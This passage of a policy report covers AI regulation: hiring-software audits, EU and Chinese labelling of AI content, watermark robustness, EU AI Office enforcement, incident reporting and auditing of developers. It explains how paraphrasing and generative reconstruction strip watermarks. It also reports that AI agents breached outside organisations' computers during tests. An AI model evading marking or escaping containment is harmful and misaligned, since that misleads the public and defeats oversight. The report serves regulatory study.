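Two employers might rent the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 50 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 25 per cent each. It needs an audit because the score outweighs each of the other results. The second gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each and the test 20 per cent. Because the score doesn't outweigh the interview, the wording of the rules requires no audit as long as the score never overrules the other results. Applicants would hardly notice the difference, and nobody outside either company can see its weights.

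Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An employer that has published no audit might not use such software, might have concluded that its use falls outside the definition, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply.

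Employers also had good reasons to conclude that they weren't covered. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. A discrimination case in federal court can cost much more, and a published audit with a poor ratio could help somebody bring one. No federal agency had offered protection to employers who published their results in good faith.

This makes the published results hard to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in the 2024 study's audits were above 0.8. The tools may have been that even-handed, or employers with worse results may have found reasons not to publish them.

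New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the auditors phoned the city's hotline to test how it handled complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. The Comptroller's statement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither an audit nor any use of AI.

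Better enforcement would help with the 17 cases but would do little about employers who have lawfully placed themselves outside the rule. The city could have required every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Publishing neither would then be a breach that anyone could spot, and officials could punish a false statement. The city could also have covered any tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer gives the score. That would force some employers to pay for audits of software they barely use, but it would base the duty on a fact that somebody can check.

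Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central repository and a standard format for audits. They spent hundreds of hours searching for reports on company websites, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

### Marking AI-generated content in the EU

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act sets a very broad duty and leaves the technique for later. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as artificial. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging feasibility, a provider can consider the type of content, the cost and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially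 alter the user's input.

A provider has two main ways to mark a file. It can attach metadata, a record of where the file came from, and can sign it cryptographically to prevent forgery. Metadata is easy to read but also easily lost, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't carry it over. The other way is to add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels, sound or choice of words that people don't notice but software can find.

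The European Commission published practical advice shortly before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final voluntary code on 10 June. The Commission finalised its guidelines on the article on 20 July, 13 days before it began to apply, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. The extra time applied only to machine-readable marking, so companies that publish deepfakes, for example, had to label them from August.

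The code has separate parts for providers, who mark content, and for deployers, the businesses that use the systems and must label deepfakes and some published text. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Google signed but warned that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text written by its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

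The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, recognised the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), signatories can rely on the measures in the code, while a company that prefers another method must be able to show that it meets Article 50. A breach can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a small provider has a strong reason to sign even if it thinks its own method is better.

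### How well watermarks survive editing

"Robust" is the hardest word in Article 50(2) to turn into a number, as one well-known method of watermarking text shows. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the model towards green words. A detector with the key counts the green words.

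In an unmarked text of 200 words, about 100 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If a marked text has 150 green words, it is about seven standard deviations above the expected number, which practically never happens by accident. Now suppose that somebody rewrites the text and destroys half of the pattern, so that only about 125 words are green:

(125 − 100) ÷ 7.1 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations

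A detector set to flag texts that score above four standard deviations wrongly flags roughly one unmarked text in 30,000. It would miss the rewritten text. The provider could lower the threshold to catch it, but would then wrongly accuse more human writers of using AI. If the text were twice as long and equally damaged, it would score five standard deviations and the detector would find the mark.

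Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested this with real paraphrasing in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people had thoroughly reworded marked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to recognise it, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. Such a watermark may therefore remain detectable in a reworded essay, but probably not in a reworded social media post.

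Pictures offer more room to hide a pattern, and good watermarks can survive ordinary handling such as compression, but they are harder to protect against deliberate removal. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues added noise to marked pictures and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed between 93 and 99 per cent of the marks made by one particularly resilient method, while simpler attacks removed no more than 3 per cent. Later methods may do better. But a provider could truthfully report that 97 per cent of its marks survive one set of attacks and almost none survive another, so the regulator has to decide which attacks a mark must survive.

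That choice depends on what the marking is for. A mark that survives compression and cropping will help platforms label pictures from people who are not trying to deceive anyone. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as genuine will try to remove the mark, or will use a downloadable model and delete the code that adds it. A provider can argue that no feasible technique would stop such a person, and the text of Article 50(2) gives that argument some support. A provider may therefore fully meet the duty while doing little about the most harmful fakes.

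One advantage of the open wording is that "technically feasible" requires more as watermarks improve, without the legislature having to amend the law. But national authorities in 27 countries do most of the enforcing, and they may disagree in the meantime about what is feasible.

### China's prescribed labels

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, leave much less to interpretation. An accompanying mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, prescribes both visible and hidden labels.

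The visible label on a picture must state that AI generated the content, in characters whose height is at least 5 per cent of the picture's shortest side. On a picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the characters must be at least 54 pixels high. A video needs a similar label that stays on screen for at least two seconds at normal speed. The hidden label is a metadata entry in the file with set fields, including codes for the company that produced the content and for the item itself. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them.

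An inspector with a ruler and a metadata reader can check most of these requirements quickly, and two inspectors should reach the same answer. Small companies know exactly what to build. Chinese platforms must also check uploaded files for the metadata and add a warning when they find it. The rules include separate wording for content that is only suspected of being artificial.

Metadata disappears in a screenshot, and anyone can crop out a visible label. China's rules forbid people to remove or forge labels maliciously, which works against people the authorities can identify. Under the Chinese standard, a company can tell whether it has complied, but the public has only fairly weak assurance that a picture without a label is not AI-generated. The EU duty could lead to stronger marks, but in its first months a company has to either guess whether its marks comply or sign the code.

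A regulator could combine the two approaches by prescribing a simple metadata format for every provider now and adding a performance requirement for watermarks once researchers agree on a standard set of attacks. The regulator would have to specify both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, because a provider can improve either one by worsening the other.

### Devices that join the two sides

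Lawyers have several devices for connecting a measurement to a duty. Each deals with some of the gaps better than others.

With a margin of error, officials know how far past a threshold a result must be before they act. British prosecutors use one for breath tests, and the European Commission accepts compute estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. New York could have required a minimum number of applicants or a confidence interval for each impact ratio. Its rules instead let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This avoids the least reliable figures but leaves the smallest minorities with no information.

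A rebuttable presumption, like the EU's for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, assigns the burden of proof. It suits a crude proxy because the affected party can present better evidence. The four-fifths rule in US employment law has a weaker effect. A low ratio between two groups' selection rates prompts closer scrutiny of the employer but doesn't prove discrimination.

A safe harbour protects a company from a particular penalty if it does certain things. Local Law 144 didn't include one, which helped make the law ineffective, because an honest audit could become evidence against the employer that paid for it. A city can't grant protection from federal law, and Congress would have good reason to hesitate before doing so. If publishing a bad impact ratio gave an employer immunity, applicants who had suffered discrimination would lose their claim just when they had the evidence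 for it. A narrower safe harbour could protect an employer only while it was promptly correcting the problem.

Codes of practice and harmonised standards both turn broad legal terms into specific instructions, but a code is quicker to write. Independent experts drafted the code on marking AI-generated content. Following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance, and the same is true of the EU's code on evaluating models.

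A harmonised standard has more legal force. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, and their technical committees, where company experts do much of the work, negotiate the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers of toys and lifts have relied on this system for decades. A toy maker doesn't have to work out what "safe" means for a small part, because a standard sets out a test for whether a child could choke on it.

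AI makes the method harder to apply. Engineers can agree on the size of a child's throat, but they have no special authority to decide how much less accurate a hiring system may be for applicants over 50 than for younger ones, because that is a question about fairness. If the Act calls only for "appropriate" accuracy, a committee that supplies the figure makes a political choice on behalf of the legislature. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference, but only after the committee has spent years on the text. Legislators should settle such questions where they can, or at least tell the committee which errors matter most.

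### When the standards come late

The EU built its rules for high-risk AI systems around harmonised standards. High-risk systems include software used for hiring, lending and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. Most of the duties were due to begin in August 2026, so companies would have had over a year to adapt.

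The standards bodies missed the deadline, so as August 2026 approached, companies faced duties to ensure "appropriate" accuracy and data quality without the standards meant to explain what those words required. They could have complied in other ways, but each would have had to build its own case and hope the regulator agreed. Several member states had also been slow to appoint their regulators.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make the start of the duties depend on when the standards and other support were ready, with final dates that would apply even if they were not ready. The law the EU adopted, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has fixed dates instead. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. William Fry gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028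 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Fixed dates were the better choice. If the duties had depended on the standards, companies with people on the committees could have postponed them by working slowly. Now a late standard mainly hurts the companies that were counting on it. But they may well ask for another postponement in 2027, and they know the first request succeeded.

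Because of the delay, a job applicant in Paris, for example, has to wait sixteen months longer for the Act's checks on hiring software. Any harm in the meantime falls under older laws on discrimination and data protection, which don't require the employer or its supplier to test the software in the same way.

The EU treated content marking differently. The code and guidelines for marking also came late, but most of the duty took effect on time, with four months' grace for older systems. Starting early with an unclear duty does limited damage here, because a provider that marks its output badly can improve the mark in the next version. A company that has built a medical device around the wrong idea of "appropriate" accuracy may have to redesign and recertify it, which is a fair reason to give product makers more time. That reason is less convincing for hiring software, which suppliers update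 over the internet much as they update an image generator.

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver standards, so the EU would not have to choose between vague duties and no duties. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of compliance. The Commission has fewer engineers than the industry, so its specifications might be cruder than a negotiated standard. But even a crude specification for hiring software could set which groups to test, the minimum number of applicants in each and how to treat missing data, all of which New York left too loose.

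## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

Most of the rules described so far depend on what companies report about themselves. A developer estimates its own training compute, runs most of its own tests and writes the summary that officials read. Unless somebody else checks some of these reports, officials may not be able to tell whether a developer has been careful.

### Who can do the checking

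The cheapest way to check compliance is to use a separate team inside the company. The team can see everything, including the model's weights (its parameters), and can catch unintentional mistakes before release. But its members have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company whose product they might delay.

A developer can also hire an outside auditor, who has less at stake in any one release but usually wants to be hired again. An independent institute, such as a university centre or a non-profit, avoids that problem if the developer doesn't fund it. It usually can't demand access, though, so a developer that dislikes its findings can deny it access to the next model. A regulator can demand access and punish a refusal, but it rarely has as many specialists as the companies it supervises.

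| Checker | Access it needs | Independence | Cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Documents, colleagues, the model and its weights | Low | Lowest | Its reviews never delay or change a release |
| Paid auditor | Documents, staff interviews, and query access to repeat some tests | Moderate at best if the developer chooses and pays | Weeks of specialists' time, at the developer's expense | Every client gets a clean report, including those that later have serious incidents |
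| Independent institute | Query access without safeguards, and sometimes weights | High on money, lower on access | Similar, from grants or public funds | It sees models only after release, or publishes only what developers approve |
| Regulator | Whatever the law allows, starting with documents | High, apart from political pressure | Permanent specialist staff and secure facilities | Reports pile up and nobody sends follow-up questions |

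Documents show what a company decided and what it claims to have done. Staff can describe things nobody wrote down, such as a test that a manager stopped early. A checker with query access can give the model tasks and see whether it achieves the reported scores, provided the company connects the checker to the right version.

A checker who has the weights can also retrain the model to see whether it can do what it had refused to do. But the weights of a leading model are worth stealing, so anyone who holds a copy needs security about as good as the developer's. It is usually safer for the checker to work on the developer's machines.

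An outside checker is not necessarily competent. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's outside testing partner, let Anthropic's models breach other organisations in 2026.

### What the EU's AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes its powers in order of increasing severity. The Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92), and require the company to comply or to reduce a risk (Article 93). In the most extreme case, Article 93 also allows it to require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding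 and take no further action.

According to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 92*, the Office can evaluate a model whenever the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance, without first finding that the company lied. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must consult the AI Board before either kind of evaluation.

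The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the machines that run the model. It can specify a minimum speed, so that a developer cannot grant access but make the test too slow to be practical. It can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret.

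The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 sets the same maximum for refusing information or access as for breaking the main duties, so a company can't lower its maximum fine by refusing to answer. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for these refusals, which doesn't match the article.

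Before it can fine a company, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages. To protect business secrets, most of the evidence from other parties goes only to the company's outside lawyers and experts. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

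A full case could easily outlast the model that prompted it, since leading developers replace their models every few months. If the danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Companies may fear such an order more than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks being told to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

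### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Commission announced the requests on 1 September, as The Star reported in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

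More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, they had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. This was a sensible place to start, because an official needs no technical skill or access to check whether a company has published a summary.

The Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models harder questions, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, what access they give to external evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is especially useful because a company can hire an excellent evaluator and ignore its findings.

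In October the Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments since. It received their replies on 24 November, KultureGeek reports.

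The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal argument that the tests are beyond the Office's reach, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers hold this view. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

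The Commission's position is fairly strong for any model that was already on sale, because the exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale, but it is weaker for a model the developer had never released. If the companies win on that point, the Act will have a significant gap, because an unreleased model can attack outside computers just as well as a released one.

The Commission also published draft procedural rules on 12 October, covering access to evidence, business secrets and time limits for fines. Rijo (2026) explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the rules concern AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, not the providers of general-purpose models as such. These systems are mainly products whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI features in very large online platforms. The public could comment until 9 November, and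 the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

According to Mondaq, the Office can also interview people and inspect a company's premises when investigating these systems. Articles 91 to 93 don't give it those powers for models. The Office can therefore inspect a company's offices to investigate its chatbot, but apparently not to investigate how the company contained the underlying model during a hacking test.

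People outside the Office can also report problems. Employees and contractors of model providers can use an anonymous whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain about its provider. The general complaints tool does not cover model providers' duties, according to Help Net Security. A company hacked by a model would apparently have no formal right to complain unless it also built products on that model.

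Whether the Office has moved fast enough is a matter of judgement. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Christoph points out that under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened several cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. He thinks the early cases still made platforms take the law more seriously. By that comparison, formal proceedings this winter would be reasonably quick.

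### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice depend on the harm, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

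OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows how these deadlines might work. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If each deadline ran from that discovery, the reports would have been due on these dates:

| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | 72 hours | 23 July |
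| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| California's SB 53, if the incident qualified | 15 days | 4 August |

Even under the shortest deadline, the report would have come ten days after the attack ended. A company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time, because it discovers incidents later. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to monitor their models during tests and by making it a separate breach to miss an obvious attack.

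It is also unclear whether California would have required a report. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that this provision applied or that it didn't. The definition of an incident therefore matters more than whether developers have three days or fifteen to report one.

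The state penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the trade publication The Paypers. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015 per cent of revenue, a two-hundredth of the EU's maximum. The money alone won't discourage violations, but the fines still could, because a public finding that a company hid an incident would damage its reputation.

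New York has done more than California to create bodies that can check what developers report. The Paypers describes a registration portal that large frontier developers must use by 1 January 2027, and a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) to oversee those developers. The state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks.

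A register of developers is a simple way to reduce the problem of null compliance that weakened New York City's law on hiring software, because it gives DIGIT a list of the companies that should be filing reports. But a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt won't be on the list. The state may take action against developers that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how. The university centre's value will depend largely on whether developers have to give it access to their models before release.

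### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois goes further than either state by requiring independent audits. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The gap is useful because it gives auditors a year of records to examine.

Two bills introduced in California in 2025 addressed who the auditors should be. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a public register and giving people a way to report misconduct by enrolled auditors. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. As introduced, it also gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries.

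The register is the safer idea. It would help a regulator notice when one auditor had approved several companies that later had serious incidents, though enrolling wouldn't prove that an auditor was any good. Certification under SB 813 would give developers a stronger reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state would have to be willing to withdraw its approval from a lenient certifier, even if many developers relied on it.

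### What an audit can establish

In a compliance audit, an outside auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own published framework require. Suppose the company promised in its framework to test every new frontier model for hacking ability before release. The auditor should first use the company's service records to list the models customers have used, then look for a test report on each one. An auditor who started from the test reports would miss any model the company never tested.

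For each model, the auditor would check that the version tested was the version on sale, which a digital fingerprint of the weights can confirm. The auditor would also read a random sample of test records, repeat a few tests and interview the people who ran them. Meeting minutes and emails can show whether managers saw a worrying result before they approved the release. Comparing the company's internal incident log with its reports to the state would show whether it had left out any incidents.

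A random sample is good at finding common problems and poor at finding rare ones. If at least 5 per cent of a developer's test sessions broke its containment rules, an auditor who read 59 sessions at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

But if a single session out of 10,000 had gone badly wrong, the chance of picking it would be only 0.6 per cent. Auditors can raise that chance by searching for warning signs, such as sessions with unexpected internet traffic. Whistleblowers and incident reports are still better sources for rare events.

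After the audit, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the company followed its framework, apart from listed exceptions, and that its reported scores are reproducible. This doesn't establish that the model is safe, because a company with a weak framework can pass easily. An audit report should therefore describe the company's main commitments under the framework alongside the verdict.

### The White House Accord and embedded evaluators

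American companies have also voluntarily promised to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

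Two months later, the companies still had no auditors in place, though they had agreed to have them by the end of December. A company that misses that date will probably face only embarrassment. Audit results will also be hard to compare if each company writes its own controls, because auditors can check only against the criteria they are given.

Voluntary audits could still be useful practice. Companies and auditors would learn which records they need, and Congress could then write a more workable law. Tam notes that several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and testing before release, but none had become law.

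Embedded evaluators would be outsiders who work inside a developer for long periods. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally and hear about accidents that never reach an official report, both of which an annual auditor would probably miss.

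Evaluators can also lose their independence more easily under this arrangement, because they work with the developer's staff every day and depend on the developer for access. To make the promise credible, the developer should name the evaluators, publish what they are allowed to see, and let them report a serious danger to the government without the developer's permission. If it ends an evaluator's access, it should also have to explain why publicly.

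### Capture and the shortage of skilled staff

An auditor is captured when it starts to serve the company it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery. An auditor that expects its contract to be renewed may give the company the benefit of the doubt on each small question, and so may a young engineer on its staff who hopes to work for the company one day.

Auditors may try to please the developers who hire them. The regulator can reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund to which all developers contribute. It can also make developers change auditors every few years, ban auditors from taking jobs with recent clients, and repeat a few randomly chosen audits. These measures cost money, and each new auditor has to learn how the developer works. Having the regulator choose the auditor is probably the most important measure, because it removes the auditor's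 main reason to please the developer.

When choosing experts to evaluate models on its behalf, the European Commission must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Few people can test the most advanced models, and many of them learned how by working with developers, so a strict ban would be cleaner but could exclude many qualified experts. The provider can object to an expert it considers unsuitable, which protects it from being evaluated by competitors but could also let it delay the evaluation.

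Regulators can also come under pressure. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. Soares reports that Trump had threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it fined Google €890 million under a competition law.

A shortage of staff is the more immediate problem. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

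A rough calculation shows how little 40 people can check. If the Office wanted to run one test on each of the Code's four main risks for 30 models, roughly the number above the EU's compute threshold in mid-2025, it would need 120 tests. With three people spending 20 working days on each, that comes to:

120 × 3 × 20 = 7,200 working days

At 220 working days a year, this work would take one person about 33 years, or occupy most of the safety unit for a year. The staff also have to read reports, answer companies' questions and prepare legal cases.

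The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 independent experts who can advise the Office on evaluation, but most have university jobs and none works full-time for the Office in that role. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). When the Office tests a model through the developer's service, the developer's machines do most of the computing, so the Office doesn't need its own large cluster.

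The Office also doesn't need to test everything. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, yet the possibility of an audit keeps many people honest. The Office can have the same effect if developers can't predict which models or claims it will check, and if it concentrates on the few companies with the most capable models. Random checks work less well for catastrophic risks, because one missed model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. For those risks, the Office should test every model that might be the first to reach a dangerous ability, even if it has to accept other companies' reports largely on trust.

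American regulators have less money and legal power to test models. The federal testing centre has $10 million a year for all its evaluations, and SB 53 gives California's officials no power to test a model themselves. A regulator with these limits could borrow evaluators from a university, as New York plans to, or rely on tests other governments have already run.

### When a self-report looks wrong

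Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and outside researchers then find that the public version solves far more. A regulator with powers like the AI Office's could proceed in this order:

1. **Establish what the developer tested.** Tell the company to keep all its records. Ask which version it tested, with what tools and how many attempts. The contradiction may disappear here, because the two groups may have tested different things.

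2. **Ask for raw records.** The regulator should choose the test sessions itself and request a list of every run, including those the company abandoned. It can compare these with records held by others, such as a cloud company's bills or an outside evaluator's original report. Methods for verifying hardware use could help here once they are reliable.

3. **Talk to the staff.** The people who ran the tests should be able to speak without their managers present, and should know how to contact the regulator anonymously.

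4. **Run a small test.** If the model really solves 10 per cent of such tasks, it should pass about 4 out of 40 new ones. The chance of it passing 10 or more is about 1 in 200, so that result would be good evidence that the reported figure is wrong or came from different conditions.

5. **Let the developer respond.** Repeat the test with the company's preferred harness if it blames the difference on the tools. An honest company can often explain a gap quickly, and the explanation may improve the regulator's own tests.

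6. **Decide how far to escalate.** If the error makes no difference to safety, a corrected report may be enough. If the model has an ability for which the developer has no adequate protections, the regulator should require them, or restrict the model until they are in place.

The regulator should skip steps in the enforcement process if the company destroys records, refuses access or keeps changing its account, or if the model's suspected ability could cause severe harm within days. In the second case, it should impose interim measures before working out whether the false report was a mistake, negligence or a lie, because the answer affects the fine but not how dangerous the model is in the meantime.

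## Revising the rule as the technology changes

Even a well-enforced rule stops serving its purpose if its threshold goes out of date. A fixed compute threshold can become outdated because developers need less compute each year to build a model with a given ability and use more compute each year to train their largest models.

### The same ability with less compute

Suppose legislators set a threshold at 10²⁵ operations because models of that size can help somebody carry out a serious attack. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a developer can reach the same ability with:

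10²⁵ ÷ gᵗ

If the compute needed to build an equally dangerous model falls by a factor of 3 each year, after two years it will be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a ninth of the original amount. At a factor of 6, it will be about 2.8 × 10²³, or a thirty-sixth. In either case, the developer could build such a model and stay far below the threshold.

Researchers disagree widely about the real rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of published estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year, including margins of error. The author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50.

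The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A 2024 analysis of 231 language models, summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), covered only main training and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a gain of around 1.6 times a year with training data and model size held constant. This estimate excludes improvements in data, which may account for much of the progress.

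The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI included later training and looked at how little compute developers needed to match an ability that another model already had. It found that efficiency rose 16-fold or 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how it averaged the results. Catching up can take very little compute because developers can use distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of that model's training compute.

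Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures how good the methods are. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models, so the yearly gain in efficiency is:

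e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on k. Two of the Llama families implied yearly gains of four or five times, and the third implied 20 times. The full range was 1 to 50 times.

A single rate may also misdescribe progress, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the evidence for this pattern conclusive. Epoch AI is less sure, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations and the researchers extrapolated to 10²³. If the pattern holds, dangerous abilities will reach small training runs more slowly than a constant rate suggests.

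| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
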